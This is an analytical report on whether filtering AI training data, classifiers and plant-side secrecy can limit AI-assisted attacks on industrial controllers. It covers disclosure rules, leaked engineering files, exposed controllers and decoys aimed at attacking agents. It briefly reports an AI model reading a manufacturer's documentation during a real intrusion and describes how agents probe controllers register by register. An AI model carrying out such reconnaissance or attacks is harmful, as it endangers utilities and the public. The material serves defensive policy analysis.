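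Anthropic has also tried to limit these skills directly. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, which reproduces the company's April 2026 announcement, mentions experiments during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cyber. This is consistent with the experiments having partly worked, but there is no version of Opus 4.7 trained without them for comparison, and the method may not have involved pretraining data.

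Any such separation may not last long. Opus 5 made 131 working attacks on the Firefox engine, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8, though neither had deliberate cyber training. In early September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. The gain could reflect general progress, targeted training or both.

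Even if a model can't derive some techniques, removing them would hurt defenders. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model receives a flawed version of a browser component and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an attack from them. The patch is meant for defense, but it also shows an attacker where the flaw was. Public code repositories contain huge numbers of such fixes. They hold much of the information an attacker needs, but filtering them out would make a model worse at repairing software.

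Attack knowledge also appears in small pieces inside other documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents. Descriptions of attacks are probably scattered in the same way through administrators' guides, software documentation and news reports. Filtering single tokens would help, but someone would still have to decide which sentences in a guide to securing a server count as attack knowledge.

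Anthropic makes a similar decision when people use its models. Its classifiers for Opus 5 let any user look for flaws in source code, but block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are more common among attackers. Verified defenders can have some blocks lifted. A training filter can't make these distinctions, because it acts before anyone knows who will use the model or for what. But Casper and colleagues emphasise that filtering has an advantage for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off an external classifier, while restoring knowledge the model never learned takes more work.

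### Facts about industrial products

Filters seem better suited to knowledge of particular products. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. How a particular make of controller arranges its memory fits that description. The manufacturer could have arranged it differently, so a model that has never read about it can't work it out. By contrast, a model might reconstruct a missing piece of biology from everything else it knows about cells. Narrow filters may therefore work better on device manuals than they have on scientific topics, though nobody appears to have tested this.

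A filter is also more likely to remove a rare fact completely than a common one. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the documents that contain a given fact, each independently. If 1,000 documents describe a common hacking technique, about 50 get through. In the experiment with made-up facts, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of repetitions, so cutting 1,000 appearances to 50 would undo less than half of the gain in accuracy. If only ten documents describe an obscure controller's protocol, the chance that the filter catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In practice, the ten might be copies of one manual, and the filter would then probably catch or miss them together.

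Missing product knowledge can stop an agent. In PLCBench, it kept most of the models from getting a single valid reading from two of the four controllers. In theory, developers could make agents fail in the same way on many more devices by training models without manuals, protocol descriptions or the software libraries that implement those protocols.

But an attacker can give the model the manual. A 500-page manual with 500 words per page would be roughly 330,000 tokens, and Beam can take in a million tokens at once. An agent with web access can find the manual without human help, and Claude consulted the manufacturer's documentation during the Monterrey attack. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test suggests that a filtered model would use such a manual nearly as well as an unfiltered one.

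O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a human could search for it too, so the model adds less. This is more reassuring for a single fact than for a 500-page manual, which an agent can read in minutes and immediately apply to the target device.

A filter on product knowledge would matter mainly where the documentation is hard to get. Some protocols have no public manual, and what outsiders know about them comes from a few researchers who took the devices apart. Old manuals disappear from the web, but a model trained on them might still remember what they said. A filter would prevent that. Even then, an attacker with enough money can buy the device and have an agent experiment on it, as Forescout's researchers did with a WAGO controller.

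How much filtering would hurt defenders depends on how they work. A plant's own engineers usually have the manuals for their equipment and can give them to a model as easily as an attacker can. A small utility without specialists would lose more, because someone there might describe a fault to a chatbot without knowing which document to look in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let a model consult it only for trusted users. That would suit industrial products fairly well, because vendors know who their customers are. It wouldn't limit what an open-weight model can access, because users can connect the model to any documents they like.

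### Comparing the layers

| Layer | In the training data? | Could a filter separate it? | Could search or tools replace it? | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General technique | Abundant | Poorly, except perhaps for text on exploitation | Largely, and a capable model can derive some of it | High |
| Product knowledge | Much of it, in manuals and code | Fairly well, by the names of products and protocols | Yes, if documentation or a device is available | Moderate |
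| Site knowledge | Only leaks and published analyses | Sometimes, by file format or by removing names | Only by finding a leak or observing the site | Low |
| Process knowledge | The physics, but few facts about any one plant | The plant's facts sometimes, the physics no | Only with documents or measurements from the plant | Low for the plant's facts, very high for the physics |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured them for cyberattacks. They suggest that filters cause the least inconvenience where they remove the least information useful to attackers. For example, deleting leaked site details would inconvenience almost nobody, but attackers could seldom have relied on those details.

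Filtering would probably remove little process knowledge. A model that understands how pressure builds up in a closed pipe can help an attacker plan damage, but it can also help an engineer decide where to put a relief valve, so developers are unlikely to remove fluid mechanics from the training data. To plan an attack on a particular plant, an attacker would also need facts such as the size of its tanks and the strength of its pumps, which are rarely in the data to begin with.

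Even if defenders didn't object to broad filters, developers would lose training text that might be useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that, given enough computing power, a language model may learn best from data with no quality filter at all. The paper is about filtering for quality rather than danger, but if its argument is right, developers of the largest models have a growing reason to keep text they would once have thrown away, and they would have to justify every document they removed for safety.

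### What changes as models generalise better

A model generalises when it applies what it learned from some examples to cases it hasn't seen. The better it does this, the less it needs to have read about a particular technique. Casper and colleagues note that language models are surprisingly able to infer knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data, and ask whether a model could gain dangerous abilities from data that a filter has approved. A model could probably work out general attack techniques this way to some extent, because people originally worked them out from their understanding of computers.

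The measurements so far point in the other direction. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as they trained larger models. But Beam has about 280 times as many weights as the largest model they trained, and they tested recall and prediction of medical text, not the ability to work out missing knowledge over hours of reasoning and experiment. They also mention that models which learn efficiently might learn from just a few examples that a filter missed. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger in the largest models.

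For facts about a plant, it's possible to say more precisely what better generalisation can do. Let *p*(*t*) be the true share of plants with configuration *t*, among all those that fit what is publicly known, and let *q*(*t*) be the probability that a model gives to *t*. The model's average uncertainty about a plant it hasn't seen is then

−Σ p(t) log₂ q(t) = H(T|G) + Σ p(t) log₂ [p(t)/q(t)]

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect reasoner with all general knowledge. The second term, which is never negative, measures how far the model's predictions about plants differ from how plants really are. Better training and generalisation shrink the second term and filtering enlarges it, but none of them affects the first.

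In the earlier example, four actuators are on a controller with 200 registers, and nine plants in ten follow a convention. If a model's knowledge includes the convention and how often engineers depart from it, the uncertainty is about 10.4 bits. Without any knowledge of the convention, and with every arrangement treated as equally likely, it is 30.5 bits. Filtering could therefore add at most about 20 bits, which means at least 20 more yes/no observations for the attacker. An agent with a live connection might make those in minutes, and a stolen project file would make all of them unnecessary.

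Better generalisation can also recover some of those bits. A model that has never read about the convention may notice, after seeing a few other controllers, that engineers tend to put related devices next to each other. It may also choose observations that each rule out more possibilities. Both abilities reduce how often an attacker has to interact with the plant, which gives defenders fewer chances to notice the attack.

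They can't reduce that number to zero. Two waterworks could look the same in every public source even though one has its drain valve on register 4 and the other on register 140. A model that has observed neither plant has the same training and receives the same question in both cases, so it is equally likely to give any particular answer at either plant. Its chances of being right at the two plants therefore can't add up to more than 100 percent. If the valve is equally likely to be on any of 200 registers, the average chance of a correct first answer is half a percent, however capable the model is. To do better, the model needs a reading from the controller, a page from the project file or an answer from someone who works there.

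## Protecting information about the target at its source

Plant owners and their contractors have the controllers, project files and employees that could supply the missing facts. If they kept those facts secret, even the most capable model would have to guess them. But cryptographers have long advised against relying on this kind of secrecy.

### Keys and configurations

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. The modern form of this rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to build and use a cipher machine, so the enemy will probably get one eventually. Changing a key is then much easier than replacing every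 machine, which is slow and expensive.

A good key is random, few people hold it, and its owner can change it quickly. A plant's configuration has none of these properties, because engineers follow conventions when they set it up, suppliers and contractors have copies of it, and much of it stays in place for decades. An owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle therefore assumes that attackers already know the configuration, and relies on passwords and other access controls. In the Monterrey attack, Claude found the server and read its documentation, but it couldn't guess the password.

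A password is also hard to guess because a login page reveals only whether the whole password is right. There are about 3.2 × 10²¹ possible passwords of 12 letters and digits, so finding a random one at a million guesses a second would take about 50 million years on average. If the page also showed which characters were right, 62 guesses would be enough, because the attacker could try twelve a's, then twelve b's, and so on. An unprotected controller gives similar partial feedback. The four actuators in the earlier example could be arranged on 200 registers in over 1.5 billion ways, but an attacker who can test one register at a time and see the effect needs at most 200 tests.

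The legal scholar Swire (2004) asked in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* when openness improves security and when it harms it. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), one factor in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attack. This helps explain why secrecy mattered more at Natanz, where Stuxnet's makers got little feedback, than it would at a plant whose controller an AI agent can query directly.

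At such a plant, secrecy may only delay the attacker. Even a short delay helps if defenders are monitoring the network, but otherwise it does little good.

Owners and governments can guard information about a plant in several ways. None of these protects knowledge of general attack techniques, and most product knowledge is already public.

| Measure | Layer it mainly protects | Effect on prior reconnaissance | Effect on live reconnaissance |
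|---|---|---|---|
| US disclosure rules | Site and process knowledge in government files | Blocks public-records requests | None |
| Control of contractors' files | Site and process knowledge | Makes theft and leaks less likely | Little |
| Taking controllers off the internet | Site knowledge and some process knowledge | Removes them from search services | Blocks the direct route |
| Separating readings from permission to change settings | Process knowledge | Little, because an intruder can still copy readings | Makes trial and error harder |
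| Planted false information | Site knowledge | Can mislead a thief | Can mislead an intruder and raise an alarm |

### American disclosure rules

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States, began restricting access to what it now calls Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) sets out the rule, which covers detailed engineering, design or vulnerability information that could help someone plan an attack, but not the general location of a facility. FERC can designate information as CEII for up to five years and can renew the designation.

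The rule gives several groups access because they need the information. Landowners near a project can get detailed drawings of its route without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in a FERC proceeding can ask for the full documents if they sign a protective agreement. Other applicants must explain why they need the information, and an official weighs that need against the information's sensitivity.

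However, the rule covers only information that federal agencies receive or produce. In June 2026, six grid operators and eight utilities asked FERC to improve protection for the rest. Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) explains that grid operators, developers and consultants often exchange the same kind of data without the same safeguards, in many cases because FERC requires the exchange. Data for calculating power flows also tends to include details of neighbouring networks, so someone who can't get details of a network from its operator may get them from a neighbour with weaker rules.

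New York's grid operator alone has processed between 1,421 and 2,461 requests for such information a year, mainly about connecting new projects to the grid. If each request had a 0.1 percent chance of ending in a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 76 to 91 percent. One leak wouldn't expose the whole grid, because the requests concern different documents. But the petitioners worry that attackers could use advanced analysis to combine disclosures that look harmless on their own.

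They want recipients to attest to using protections such as encryption and access controls, but concede that overly strict rules could obstruct new power lines and research on grid reliability. They also propose requiring applicants to ask the grid operator or transmission company before asking FERC. Some of those companies might have commercial reasons to refuse.

A second programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), covers security information that companies voluntarily give the government, such as assessments of their own weaknesses. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, only trained government staff and contractors who need the information can see it, and it is exempt from public-records laws. But the handling rules apply only to the government's copy. According to DHS's *Using & Disseminating PCII*, companies may use their own copies as they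 see fit, so an intruder may find the same document on the company's network.

The promise of secrecy encourages companies to report problems, but it also limits how safety regulators can use what they learn. eCFR's *FOIA exemptions and restrictions on use of PCII*, the text of the regulation, bars agencies from using the information for other regulatory purposes without written consent. An inspector who learned of a faulty safety system this way would probably have to establish the fault independently before ordering a repair. Companies can't use the programme to avoid making reports that the law already requires.

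### Engineering files held by contractors

Owners sometimes reveal information themselves, as Iran did with photographs of the control room at Natanz. Theft from a contractor is harder for them to prevent. In 2022, hackers broke into Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works on power projects across the United States. The breach exposed transmission data and model files for utility projects, according to Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners.

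ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* describes a criminal who claimed to have taken 892 files from Pickett and Associates, a Florida firm that designs and surveys power lines. The files allegedly concern three American utilities, and the seller wanted 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000. Even if the files are genuine, surveys of power lines show where the towers stand but don't show which control-system address opens a circuit breaker.

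Criminals who extort companies also publish stolen files for anyone to download. The security company Mandiant identified more than 3,000 such leaks in 2021, about 1,300 of them from industrial organisations likely to use OT. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one in seven of the industrial leaks exposed sensitive OT data. One contained a hydroelectric producer's list of user privileges and passwords. Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk to critical OT* lists network diagrams and images of operator panels among the leaked files. Mandiant expected a closer search of a few leaks to uncover more, according to the same article, and a language model can now do much of that searching.

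An owner can limit the damage from a leak by giving each contractor only the files needed for the job and having the contractor delete them afterwards. This may slow repairs, because an engineer who comes to fix a pump at night needs the drawings. Once a file has leaked, nobody can recall it, and the owner can quickly change only some of the facts in it, such as passwords.

Attackers also take such files from the plants themselves. Dragos' *Launched*, the introduction to its 2026 annual report, describes a group that steals alarm data and configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, several state-aligned groups have begun to map control loops, partly by using such files. Engineers need these files for their work, so owners can't simply block access to them.

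### Controllers on the public internet

Anyone who queries an exposed controller can learn about the site. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 134,000 internet hosts had exposed industrial control services in early 2026, up about 4 percent since 2024. Defenders use Censys's search service to find exposed equipment, but NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list the service among the attackers' tools in their August 2026 advisory.

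In July 2026, CISA warned of attacks on controllers exposed to the internet at American water utilities. The attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed the controllers' addresses to disconnect them. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand for long periods and tell customers to boil their water. In a survey cited by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Taking the controllers off the internet would have blocked this way in, but keeping the details of water treatment secret would not have prevented the attacks, because they apparently required little process knowledge.

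Obscurity can also hinder defenders. About 70 percent of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where public registration data often lists the telephone company instead of the equipment's owner. A researcher who finds a vulnerable controller may therefore have no way to warn the utility. Vendors and contractors sometimes install mobile modems without documenting them, so the utility may not know about the connection.

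The number of exposed controllers is uncertain. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports 4,148 exposed hosts worldwide from the manufacturer Rockwell, 2,945 of them in the United States, while another count found about 1,512 there. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes such differences to counting methods, not to changes in exposure.

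Forescout traces warnings about exposed controllers back to 2011. Some controllers remain exposed partly because their remote sites have no practical connection except a mobile one. The IT Nerd quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, as saying that some old systems can't easily be replaced, or even isolated without serious operational problems. CISA advises owners to route remote access through a secure gateway instead of directly to the controller. This keeps the connection and hides the controller from casual searches, but it doesn't stop an intruder who comes through the office network.

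### Separate permissions and planted decoys

Operators need detailed readings to run a plant safely, but an intruder can use the same readings to see whether an attack is working. In PLCBench, agents that saw more of the process succeeded more often. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that access to detailed readings should not automatically include permission to change settings. They deliberately left their test controllers writable, so agents that could read a controller could almost always change it too.

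Owners can enforce the separation with a one-way gateway, which lets data leave the plant network but lets nothing in. An intruder in the office network could then copy months of readings but couldn't test commands through that connection. The intruder could still do some planning with the readings alone. The researchers who found 27 ways to overflow a tank had trained their model only on stored readings.

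Zhou and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. It should cause operators little trouble if they can still see everything, but some engineers have to watch a process while they adjust it. An intruder who took over one of these engineers' accounts would have permission to do both.

Defenders can also use false information to make an intruder's observations unreliable. Booz Allen sells a product that plants cues in a network to lure attacking AI agents towards decoys and records how the agents choose their next step. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that coordinated countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95 percent in Booz Allen's own tests. Booz Allen benefits from a high figure, and human attackers or newer models may be harder to fool.

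Decoys could help defenders detect an intruder. Suppose a network has one real controller and nine decoys, and the intruder can't tell them apart. If the intruder tries them in random order, there is a 90 percent chance of touching a decoy before the real controller. No employee has a reason to use a decoy, so any contact with one is a warning. Decoys also have the properties of a good key, because the owner can place them at random, tell only a few people where they are and move them easily.

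A process is harder to fake. A decoy fails if an intruder opens a valve and the simulated tank doesn't drain. An owner could also plant false drawings among the project files, but these could mislead a repair crew or firefighters as well as a thief. Staff would still need a true set, and attackers would then look for it.

### Reach compared with a filter

An owner who takes a controller off the internet closes that route to every attacker, whichever AI model they use. A filter on one developer's training data could hinder attacks on any plant, but only by people who use that developer's models. If an attacker could choose among ten capable models, and each developer independently had an 80 percent chance of filtering, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one model was unfiltered. The attacker could also give a filtered model the manual that was left out of its training data.

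Protecting a single plant helps most against attackers who have chosen that plant. Opportunistic attackers can move on to another, so total harm may hardly change unless many owners protect their plants.

A few AI developers could probably act faster than thousands of plant owners, many of whom have left controllers exposed despite years of warnings. That is a reasonable argument for filtering training data where it works, but filtering can't stop an exposed controller from responding to queries.

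Owners can also reduce the amount of data AI developers need to filter. A project file that never reaches the public web is unlikely to enter any developer's training data, even if the developer doesn't filter.
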